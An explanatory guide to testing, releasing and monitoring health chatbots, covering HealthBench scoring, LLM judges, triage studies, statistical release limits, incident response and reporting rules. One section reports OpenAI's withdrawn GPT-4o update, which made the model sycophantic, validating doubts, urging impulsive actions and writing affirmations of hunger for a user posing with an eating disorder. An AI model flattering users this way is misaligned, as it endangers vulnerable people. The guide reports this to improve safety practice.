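Benchmarks often test a model by itself, but users get a model with standing instructions, memory, records, search and an interface. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on a test of clinicians' tasks by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians. The product improved the answers here, but an outdated memory or a seller's web page could make them worse.

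The model that answers a request can depend on the product used to send it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safeguards flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the coding tool Claude Code passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while developers using the model directly got a refusal by default. A team that tests through a different route from its users may not see the answers they get.

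The test settings should also match ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* explains that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, where the model does the least work before answering, because the vast majority of usage is at that level. Free ChatGPT users get GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, so a good score for the larger GPT-6 Astra is weak evidence that they receive good answers.

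Testers can run each important vignette in several test accounts. One account is empty, and the others each hold a relevant memory, an outdated memory or another person's records. Testers should read the answers on a phone, where a warning at the end of a long reply may be off the screen.

### How HealthBench works

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known test of health conversations. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version, describes 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 scoring criteria. OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Scoring works as follows:

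1. The model under test answers the last message in a conversation.
2. An LLM judge, called the grader, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. It repeats this for every criterion.
3. Software adds up the points for the criteria that the answer met and divides the sum by the total of the positive points available.
4. The final score is the average across conversations, each of which counts equally.

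Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The example below uses invented criteria for the woman who wants to stop her blood pressure tablets because her readings are normal.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to keep taking the tablets until she has spoken to her prescriber | +8 | Met | Not met |
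| Asks which medicine she takes | +4 | Not met | Met |
| States that normal readings mean she is cured | −6 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% | (4 − 6) ÷ 12 = −17% |

Answer B could put her in danger, but it would hardly affect the average. If nine other conversations scored 100%, the average for all ten would be 88%.

The choice of grader also affects the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% on 250 of HealthBench's hardest conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader, compared with 2% in OpenAI's original results. The smaller sample and different settings may explain part of this gap, so a team should compare two scores only if the grader and the settings were the same.

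### Late-2026 scores and what they hide

OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra are among the most recent. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus tests 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. HealthBench Professional is newer and covers clinicians' tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
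| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench, it deducts about 3 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. It also corrected Astra's scores nearly three weeks after publishing them because it had misconfigured the tests.

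OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point where differences in score no longer reliably reflect differences in quality. Disagreement among physicians may contribute to this. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that 94.1% of the cases used to check the grader had ratings from only two physicians, so most disagreements were one-to-one ties.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring progress. About a third of its examples come from physicians' attempts to expose weaknesses in models, and it over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. However, OpenAI both built the test and ran its own models on it. The test separates the best models well, but its questions come from clinicians' work, so it is a poor substitute for a test in which a frightened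 patient leaves out an important fact.

The exact scores also depend on how physicians word the criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) split criteria that combined several requirements. This lowered six models' scores on HealthBench Professional by 0.6 to 2.9 points but didn't change their ranking.

Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index*, an independent ranking, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 58. The index combines tests of medical knowledge, record reading, office work and other skills, but no test in it directly measures whether a chatbot sends patients to emergency care. Artificial Analysis advises that individual tests may be more informative for a specific use.

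A chatbot's summaries can score high for accuracy and still leave out important facts, such as an allergy that makes a medicine dangerous. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the best accuracy score on a test of long medical records is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, but the best completeness score is only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Overall benchmark scores can also hide weakness on a rare but serious task. Only 9.6% of HealthBench conversations are about referring people to emergency care. If a model's score on those fell from 80% to 40%, its overall score would fall by less than four points.

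### Testing triage on more than accuracy

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, November 2026) presents SAFE-Triage, a framework for testing emergency triage tools that patients use themselves. The framework scores 13 qualities in three areas: clinical performance, communication with the patient, and the summary the tool writes for clinicians. It combines human ratings, automatic measures of the text, an LLM judge and simulated cases.

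The researchers used it to compare a tool that relied on GPT-5.2 throughout with a hybrid that asked yes-or-no questions, used a statistical model to set the urgency, and used a language model for the wording. The first four rows below come from 10,030 hospital cases and the last two from 40 vignettes.

| | GPT-5.2 tool | Hybrid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the exact urgency level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
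| Under-triage, all cases | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Under-triage, most urgent cases | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Under-triage, acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Consistency of the urgency level over 20 runs | 85% | 100% |
| Clinicians' rating for clarity, out of 6 | 5.98 | 4.96 |

The GPT-5.2 tool had an overall under-triage rate of 13.1%, but it rated two-thirds of the most urgent patients too low. Nearly all of those ratings were only one level too low on the five-level scale, and a chatbot would probably send a patient at either level to emergency care. The hybrid rated 45.1% of the most urgent patients at least two levels too low, which is much more worrying.

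The hybrid was also perfectly consistent despite its poor results, so consistency doesn't show that a tool is correct. Those results don't count against red-flag rules that set a minimum urgency, because the hybrid's statistical model replaced the language model's assessment and could lower the urgency as well as raise it. The comparison also somewhat disadvantaged the hybrid. In the 40 vignettes, the simulated patient could tell the GPT-5.2 tool that they didn't know something, but could answer the hybrid only with yes or no, and any symptom missing from the notes was treated as a "no".

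The automatic measures of communication were little help. The hybrid scored better on a standard readability formula, but clinicians found the GPT-5.2 tool clearer. Clinicians and lay raters hardly agreed on communication, and the two lay raters were healthy graduate students. A team has to ask its intended users how well its chatbot communicates, including older people and those who read with difficulty.

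Real patients would be harder to interview than the simulated patient, which expressed uncertainty in only 0.8% of its replies to the GPT-5.2 tool. The clinicians also knew which tool they were rating. In the larger analysis, the hospital had admitted every patient, and only 43 of the 10,030 were in the two least urgent levels, so Heerschap and colleagues can't tell whether either tool would recognise someone who can safely stay at home. Some apparent errors may be due to information the tools lacked, because the nurses who set the reference levels had seen the patients and their vital signs.

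### When to trust an LLM judge

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of test answers, so a team will need an LLM judge to grade most of them. Evidence on how well these judges agree with clinicians is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench's original grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for patient-facing health agents, a panel of LLM judges came within one point of clinicians' scores 93% of the time for conversation quality but 79% for safety.

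An LLM judge can be stricter than clinicians on one task and more lenient on another. In SAFE-Triage, the LLM judge gave the GPT-5.2 tool an average of 4.54 out of 6, whereas clinicians gave it 5.75. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and tested whether four models handled the missing information safely. On a sample of 50 answers, LLM judges from four companies accepted between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. Some of the shortened questions were still answerable, so the size of the difference between judges and clinicians is uncertain.

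Afrasyab also found signs that judges favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. A team should therefore choose a judge from a different company than its chatbot's model.

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, points out that a judge can score well on overall agreement with physicians by marking every criterion as met. For example, if answers meet 90% of the criteria, such a judge agrees with physicians 90% of the time but catches none of the failures. The team should measure what share of the failures found by physicians the judge also finds. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking each criterion separately, because a judge that recognises a complete answer may not recognise a safe one.

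In SAFE-Triage, giving the judge a clinician's model answer raised the correlation between its scores and the clinicians' scores for the hybrid's triage advice from 0.31 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to, because judges tend to miss the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with simpler classifiers on material that included HealthBench answers. On the errors that one classifier made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if the errors had been independent. Most of the material wasn't medical, but *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found shared weaknesses in medical grading too. The errors that were hardest for its three graders to detect included wrong doses, wrong thresholds, overconfidence and failure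 to ask for information, all of which can injure a user.

Clearer criteria may not solve this, because in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) they made judges agree more with each other but not with people.

Clinicians therefore have to audit answers that the judge passed as well as those it failed. Suppose a judge passes 9,500 of 10,000 answers, and clinicians find six unsafe ones in a random sample of 300 passes. That is 2%, which implies about 190 unsafe answers among all the passes. A team that audited only the failures would miss them all. Clinicians should decide whether each answer is safe before they see the judge's verdict, and they should read extra answers about medicines and emergencies.

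### Varying the test cases

A vignette written by a doctor in clear, correct English covers only one way a user might ask a question. The amounts in this table are suggested minimums for hazards that could cause serious injury.

| What to vary | Suggested minimum | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Ten runs of the same message, each in a new chat | The urgency changes between runs |
| Paraphrases | Five wordings from real users, including a very short one | The short message gets home-care advice |
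| Long conversations | The decisive fact comes 20 messages before the question, and the user later objects to the advice | The chatbot forgets the fact or gives in |
| Languages | Every language that the product supports, with clinicians who speak it | The translated answer loses a warning |
| Reading levels | Questions in short, misspelt phrases, and answers tested on people with limited reading skills | Readers can't explain what to do next |
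| Groups | Pairs of vignettes that differ only in age, sex, race, disability or income | The advice differs without a medical reason |

Advice should sometimes differ between groups. For example, a pregnant user should get different advice about ibuprofen, so clinicians need to decide in advance which pairs of answers should match.

The team should report failure rates for the worst-performing language and group as well as the average. In a hypothetical test set where 95% of tests are in English with a 1% failure rate and 5% are in Spanish with a 15% failure rate, the overall rate is 1.7%, which hides the problem in Spanish. The team should also check the LLM judge in each language, because agreement with English-speaking clinicians doesn't show that it can recognise a dangerous phrase in Spanish.

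### Setting a release limit for each hazard

Before testing starts, the team should use the hazard analysis to work out the highest failure rate it will accept for each hazard, and write it down. In the earlier invented example, 200 unsafe dose answers a month led to five serious injuries, or one injury for every 40 unsafe answers. A team that will accept at most one serious injury every 20 months can therefore allow no more than two unsafe answers a month. With 20,000 answers a month, that is a rate of 1 in 10,000.

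The highest failure rate the team will accept determines how many tests it needs. A chatbot that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300 of 300 independent tests. If the team sees no failures in 300 such tests, it can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because when no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

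| Independent tests with no failures | Failure rate supported, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 |

One failure raises the number of tests needed to meet the 1% limit from 300 to about 475. The team has to set the number of tests in advance, since it could otherwise keep testing until it met the limit by chance.

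The rule also assumes that the scoring catches every failure. If the LLM judge catches only half of them, 300 passes support a failure rate below about 2%, not 1%. The test cases must also resemble what users will ask, because results on 30,000 easy questions are little evidence of how the chatbot handles hard ones.

Repeated runs of one vignette don't count as independent tests. Suppose a chatbot always fails in 10% of medical situations, such as asthma that worsens slowly, and never fails in the others. If a team runs ten randomly chosen vignettes 30 times each, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten involves a situation where the chatbot fails. All 300 runs would then be clean despite a true failure rate of 10%. With 300 separately chosen situations, a clean result would be practically impossible. As Heerschap and colleagues point out, repeated runs measure how much the output varies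 but don't add clinical cases. Paraphrasing a vignette doesn't add clinical cases either.

Few teams can write 30,000 separate vignettes about doses. The rest should change the design so that safety doesn't depend on the model getting every answer right. If ordinary code applies the dose limits, the team can test that code on every allowed combination of medicine, dose and time, but it still has to test whether the model fills in the code's input form correctly. A team that can do neither has to exclude the task or accept a higher risk.

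### A release decision

In this invented example, the team set all four limits before testing. Each safety test used a separate clinical situation, and clinicians checked every result.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | At least 55 | 61 | Pass |
| Telling someone with an emergency to wait | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | 0 of 400 | Pass |
| Sending someone with a minor problem to an emergency department | Below 15%, with 95% confidence | 48 of 480 (10%) | Pass |
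| Approving a plan to stop a medicine suddenly when that is dangerous | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | 6 of 300 (2%) | Fail |

The chatbot isn't ready for release, even though its average result passes comfortably. Combining the missed emergencies with the medicine errors would give six failures in 700 tests, or 0.9%, which looks acceptable only because the emergency tests lower the overall failure rate. A higher quality score can't make up for these failures either, since clearer meal plans don't protect someone who stops taking a beta blocker.

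The team could delay the launch, or add a fixed rule that tells users not to stop these medicines before speaking to their prescriber unless they may be having a severe allergic reaction. It then needs to test the chatbot on new vignettes, because developers who have studied the six failures may fix those cases but not similar ones. It should also rerun the emergency tests, in case the new rule leads someone with a dangerous reaction to keep taking the tablets.

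## Monitoring the chatbot after release and responding to harm

Release tests cover only one version of the chatbot, and almost everything they depended on can change afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists parts of a generative AI product that may change, including the model, prompts, source retrieval method, safety checks and user interface. The team may make these changes itself, or the model's supplier may make them without warning.

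Medical guidance changes too. A new warning about a medicine can make a previously correct answer dangerous even if the software hasn't changed. What users ask also changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of answers to symptom questions are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of answers to other questions. If symptom questions grow from 20% to 40% of all questions, the overall unsafe rate rises from 0.28% to 0.46% with the same model and instructions. Drift is any such change in the chatbot's behaviour or its users that makes earlier test results unreliable.

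Most injuries happen outside the chat, so the chat log may not show them. A man who stops taking his tablets on the chatbot's advice may collapse at work three weeks later, and his log may end with him thanking the chatbot.

### What each signal misses

A team has several ways to learn that something has gone wrong, and none of them is enough alone.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
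|---|---|---|
| Automated flags | Known kinds of failure, in every conversation, within minutes | Failures that nobody thought to look for, and many omissions |
| Clinician review of sampled chats | Bad advice that reads well | Rare failures, and whatever the user did next |
| User reports | Injuries that someone connects with the advice | People who never learn that the advice was wrong |
| Follow-up questions | Whether users followed the advice and got better | Users who don't reply |
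| Donated conversations | Patterns over months, found by people outside the company | People unwilling to share their chats, and usually the outcome |
| Complaints | Serious cases that made someone angry | Harm to people who blame themselves or their illness |
| Outside research | Faults that the team's own tests share a blind spot for | The current version, because publication takes months |

Reporting has to be easy for people other than the user, because the user may be unconscious or dead. Liu and Liu propose standard reporting routes for users, caregivers and clinicians. These should work without an account, so that a relative or an emergency doctor can use them. Users will also report injuries in the chat, with messages like "I did what you said and now I'm in hospital". The software should answer these messages and also send them to the safety team.

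Some cases reach the public through doctors or courts. Doctors published the bromism case after the patient mentioned ChatGPT, and Liu and Liu cite another case report, on a delayed diagnosis of a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* includes a video about a man suing OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice. These cases can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

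Follow-up questions are the most direct way to learn about outcomes, but it is hard to know what to conclude when people don't reply. Suppose a product messages 1,000 people two days after they asked about a symptom. If 300 reply and all are fine, the result looks excellent, even if five of the other 700 are in hospital. The team should report the number who didn't reply beside the result. It should also try to reach those with the most worrying symptoms another way, such as by phone, if they had agreed to this.

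### How many conversations to read

Unsafe conversations may be rare enough that a random sample contains none. Suppose a product has a million health conversations a month and 1 in 2,000 is unsafe, for a total of 500. If clinicians read 1,000 conversations at random, the chance that they find no unsafe ones is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%.

A filter makes the reading far more productive. Suppose it flags 5% of conversations and captures 80% of the unsafe ones.

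| | Conversations | Unsafe | Expected in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Flagged | 50,000 | 400 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 950,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

Reading only flagged conversations can badly mislead the team. Suppose an update changes the chatbot's wording, and the filter still flags 5% of conversations but now catches only 40% of the unsafe ones. Clinicians who read 1,000 flagged conversations will find about four unsafe ones instead of eight. The product will look twice as safe, although just as many users are getting unsafe advice as before.

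The team therefore has to sample unflagged conversations too, but a small sample can easily miss rare unsafe ones. If clinicians read 1,000 and find none unsafe, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2,850 of the 950,000 are unsafe. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 100 unsafe conversations in this example, clinicians would have to read about 28,500.

Few teams can pay for that, but there are cheaper ways to get part of the benefit:

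- An LLM judge can read tens of thousands of unflagged conversations. Clinicians then read those it doubts, plus a random share of those it passes.
- The sample can include more questions about symptoms and conditions, which had the highest high-risk rates in the donated conversations. The team then has to weight the results to estimate a rate for the whole product.
- Each week, the team can run a file of known unsafe conversations through the filter and count how many it flags. A fall in that number reveals a failing filter within a week, though only for kinds of failure that the team already knows about.

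Detecting a change takes more reading than finding a single failure. Suppose that 0.8% of flagged conversations were unsafe before an update and 1.6% are unsafe after it. The usual formula gives the number of reviews needed on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.008 × 0.992 + 0.016 × 0.984) ÷ (0.016 − 0.008)² ≈ 2,900

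At five minutes each, the 5,800 reviews would take one clinician about 12 working weeks. A team that read 300 conversations from before the update and 300 from after it would expect to find two or three unsafe ones in the first group and about five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger increases take far fewer reviews to detect. If the rate rose from 0.8% to 4%, about 355 reviews from each period would be enough.

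### Controlling an update

Because live review is slow to detect a doubling, the team has to catch most faults before an update reaches everyone.

1. **Record what is running.** The team gives a version number to the whole product, including the model, standing instructions, filters and source library. It asks the supplier for a model version that won't change without notice.
2. **Run a fixed test set on the old and new versions.** Using the same vignettes for both makes differences easier to see. The team adds some new vignettes each time, because developers gradually learn to pass the old ones.
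3. **Release in stages.** The software assigns the new version to a random 1% of users, then perhaps 5% and 25%.
4. **Compare the two groups over the same days.** Comparing this month with last month would confuse the effect of the update with the effect of January diets.
5. **Apply a stop rule written in advance.** One confirmed answer that tells someone with an obvious emergency to wait should stop the release, with no statistics required. For less serious faults, the rule sets a rate and a number of reviews.
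6. **Keep the old version ready to run.** The team practises the return before it needs it.

Suppliers make the first step difficult because they can change or retire a model on their own schedule. According to Covington, the FDA is asking which contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to such changes. In 2024, the consultancy Innolitics suggested to the FDA rerunning a performance test every night in case a cloud supplier had changed the model, according to its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A short nightly test of the deadliest hazards is cheap and seems worth doing even if the supplier promises notice of changes.

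Staged release exposes fewer people to a faulty update, but it also takes longer to gather evidence. In the invented product above, 5% of users would produce about 2,500 flagged conversations a month, so collecting 2,900 would take five weeks. If the team tests the difference ten times during that period and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to nearly 20%. A team may reasonably accept that, since delaying an update needlessly is usually less harmful than injuring someone.

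Returning to the old version isn't always safe either. If the update added a warning about a medicine, going back would remove that warning. The team should store medical guidance separately from the model and instructions, so that it can restore an earlier version of one without changing the other.

Edits to the chatbot's standing instructions need to go through the same process as a new model, because adding a single instruction made Gemini 3.1 Pro much worse at triage.

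### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had most of these controls in April 2025 but still released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it had to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

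The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user response, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not working as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

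OpenAI acknowledged that the ChatGPT update it withdrew had validated doubts and urged impulsive actions, which could raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour. Bloomberg reported, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats, that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI gave no count of people harmed, so the withdrawal is evidence about how the company controls updates, not about injuries.

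A slower rollout alone probably wouldn't have helped, because the small trial measured approval, and people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. The comparison between versions has to include measures of harm, such as the pressure conversations from MedPRESS. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user tests look good.

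The quick change to the instructions is worth copying because it reached users a day or more before the full return. A team can prepare such emergency instructions in advance for its worst hazards.

### An incident procedure

Suppose that on Monday a chatbot company's team edits the chatbot's standing instructions to make answers shorter. On Wednesday, a woman writes to the support desk to say that her mother is in hospital with chest pain. Her mother had suddenly stopped taking bisoprolol, a beta blocker, after the chatbot told her she could stop because her readings were normal.

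The table sets out one way to respond. The roles and time limits are suggestions, and in a small company one person may fill several roles.

| Step | Who | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user | On-call clinician | 30 minutes |
| Preserve the evidence | On-call engineer, with the privacy lead | 1 hour |
| Contain the fault | Incident lead | 1 hour if the advice could kill, otherwise 24 hours |
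| Judge causation | Clinical safety lead | First view in 24 hours, full review in 14 days |
| Notify other users | Clinical safety lead | 24 hours after finding that others got the advice |
| Report outside the company | Regulatory lead | The legal deadline, and 72 hours for the model's supplier |
| Correct the fault | Engineering lead | Before the feature returns |
| Retest | A tester who didn't write the correction | Before the feature returns |

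The on-call clinician asks the daughter to tell the hospital which tablets her mother stopped and when, because the doctors may not know. The clinician doesn't argue about who was at fault.

The engineer saves the model's full input, including the instructions, memories, records and retrieved passages, along with the answer and the version number. The team needs this copy because the chatbot may answer differently if asked the same question again. The privacy lead restricts access to the copy and sets its deletion date.

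The incident lead restores last week's instructions to the chatbot without waiting to learn whether the newer ones caused the problem. Someone with the authority to do this alone must be on call at weekends. While a feature is off, the product should keep giving emergency advice and crisis line numbers. Liu and Liu make the same point about users who are locked out.

Liu and Liu match the response to the scope of the problem, from ending one conversation to disabling a feature to suspending the whole product. In their example of a mental health chatbot for young people, after a critical event the affected feature is suspended within 24 hours where feasible, and the regulator is notified within 72 hours where the law requires it.

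Twenty-four hours can be too long to leave a fault uncorrected when it affects many answers. In the earlier invented example, the product answered 20,000 dose questions a month, and every 40 unsafe answers led to one serious injury. If an update made half of those answers unsafe, one day would produce about 333 unsafe answers and eight serious injuries. A switch that turns off dose advice within an hour would prevent nearly all of those injuries.

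The team then searches for other people who got similar advice since Monday. If it finds 40, they all need a message that explains the mistake and gives the next step, such as "On Tuesday we told you that you could stop your blood pressure tablets. That may be unsafe. If you have stopped, call your doctor or pharmacist today before restarting. If you have chest pain, call an ambulance." The lock screen should show only that there is an important safety message, because someone else may see it.

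Restoring the old instructions limits the harm from the fault but doesn't correct it. The correction might be the fixed rule on stopping medicines suddenly. The tester checks it on new vignettes and reruns the emergency tests. Finally, the team adds the case to the hazard analysis and revises its estimates of how often such advice leads to injury.

### Judging whether the advice caused the injury

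An adverse event is an injury or a worsening of health to which the chatbot's advice may have contributed. The clinical safety lead has to judge how likely it is that the advice contributed. In the bisoprolol case, the lead can check the log to see whether the chatbot gave the advice before the mother stopped her tablets, ask her or her daughter whether she followed it, and ask a cardiologist whether stopping bisoprolol could explain the pain. The hardest question is whether she would have stopped anyway, perhaps because a friend had.

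Drug safety reviewers also have to judge whether a product caused harm, and many use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, with grades such as "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". They can often check whether a reaction fades when the patient stops the drug and returns if they restart it. A design team can't do the same for advice that someone followed once. Reviewers will therefore often grade injuries linked to chatbot advice as "possible", and a team that requires certainty about the cause will rarely respond to them.

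In a large product, many medical emergencies will also follow a chat by coincidence. For example, if a hypothetical chatbot has a million users a month, and 1 in 1,000 of them would have an emergency admission within a week of a chat anyway, then a thousand admissions a month will follow a chat without the chatbot causing them.

Staged release can help the team detect harm from an update if the software assigns versions at random. Both groups should then have about the same rate of coincidental hospital admissions. If people with the new version report hospital visits more often in the follow-up questions, the update is a likely cause, even if nobody can tell which visits it caused. The team would need many replies because serious injuries are rare.

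### Reporting duties for medicines, devices and chatbots

Companies that sell medicines and medical devices must report serious harm to regulators, even without proof that their product caused it. A US device maker, for example, must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to.

| Product | What the company must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine in the US | Serious and unexpected reactions | 15 days |
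| Device in the US | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Device in the EU or Great Britain | Serious incidents | 15 days, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Chatbot in the US that isn't a device | Nothing under these rules | None |

In June 2025, Great Britain introduced its current deadlines and began requiring device makers to plan how they will monitor products in use.

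Many self-management products fall into the last row or close to it. When the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for a low-risk app, it doesn't expect the maker to register or submit the product for review, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). The regulator may therefore have no list of the products people are using or of the injuries linked to them.

The EU's AI Act offers a partial remedy by requiring companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to someone's health, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty can apply even when the chatbot built on the model isn't a medical device. But the model's maker may never hear about an injury unless the company running the chatbot passes the report on. The Act also has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, which lawmakers have postponed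 along with the other rules for those systems.

The US FDA and the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, are also discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's report from a conference in October 2026, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

Liu and Liu propose basing oversight on what a system can do, regardless of how it is marketed. A "wellness" app that gives medication advice would have the same duties as a product sold for that purpose. They want companies to publish regular reports on adverse events by severity, the use and results of crisis procedures, bias audits, and each model update with its safety tests. Small releases would need documented internal checks, while a new model, a revised prompt or a new data connection might need an independent reassessment.

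The paper describes much of this as a proposal untested in practice. Its clearest near-term step is standardised adverse-event reporting, which a company can begin without a new law.

### The trade in the FDA's discussion paper

In its August 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before it goes on sale, in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the original tests against set thresholds, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervision. According to Arnold & Porter, it also wants advice on how to divide these duties among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

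One practical argument for accepting less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards is that the range of possible inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing. The FDA acknowledges this in its paper, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly favours the trade because a study before release captures a single version, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it has any sales. Innolitics sells services to device makers, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point about versions is sound.

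Lenz is more sceptical. She writes that the FDA has previously offered to accept later data in place of earlier evidence but has been reluctant to do so in practice. She also points out that current quality rules require a new check when a company changes a product's design, but a generative AI product can drift without any distinct change. The proposed monitoring may need new legal powers.

Relying on monitoring after release instead of testing beforehand makes sense for hazards too rare for any affordable test to find. It makes much less sense for a fault that 300 vignettes would reveal, because users would be injured by a problem the company could have found cheaply before release. Monitoring can also miss these injuries, because a sample of conversations can't show who ended up in hospital.

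The FDA is trying a version of this in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### What companies have published

The best-known health safety figures from a chatbot company concern mental health. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

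The same signs of suicidal intent appeared in 0.05% of messages, a third of the share of users who showed them. Both figures are correct, but publishing only the message figure would make the problem look smaller. A safety report should give both percentages and the number of people involved.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut responses falling short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of test answers meeting those standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 27% to 92% for psychosis. These figures are useful, and few companies have published anything similar, but they measure answers against OpenAI's own rules and don't include what happened to users. Multiplying the 9%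 failure rate for suicide by 1.2 million people also wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many receive a failing answer, because the test conversations may be harder than ordinary ones.

Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its first community safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Its stated subject is preventing violence and other community safety issues, so it may contain little about wrong doses or missed emergencies. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also begun a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The disclosed incidents concerned misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that its developers didn't intend, not medical advice.

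### Objections to monitoring and reporting

Cost is the most common objection. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring "should not be overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to the trade magazine 24x7, and wants new standards to apply only to medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, because abrupt category lines would encourage companies to design around them. Liu and Liu expect large platforms to absorb the recurring costs of audits and monitoring, but think start-ups and hospitals may struggle. They acknowledge that nobody has reliable cost figures yet.

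A small team can cut its review costs by updating the chatbot less often. If each update needs 5,800 reviews, checking four updates a year costs a third as much as checking twelve, and users encounter fewer untested changes. Shared test sets and clinician panels would also help. A company that can't afford to monitor dose advice at all probably shouldn't offer it.

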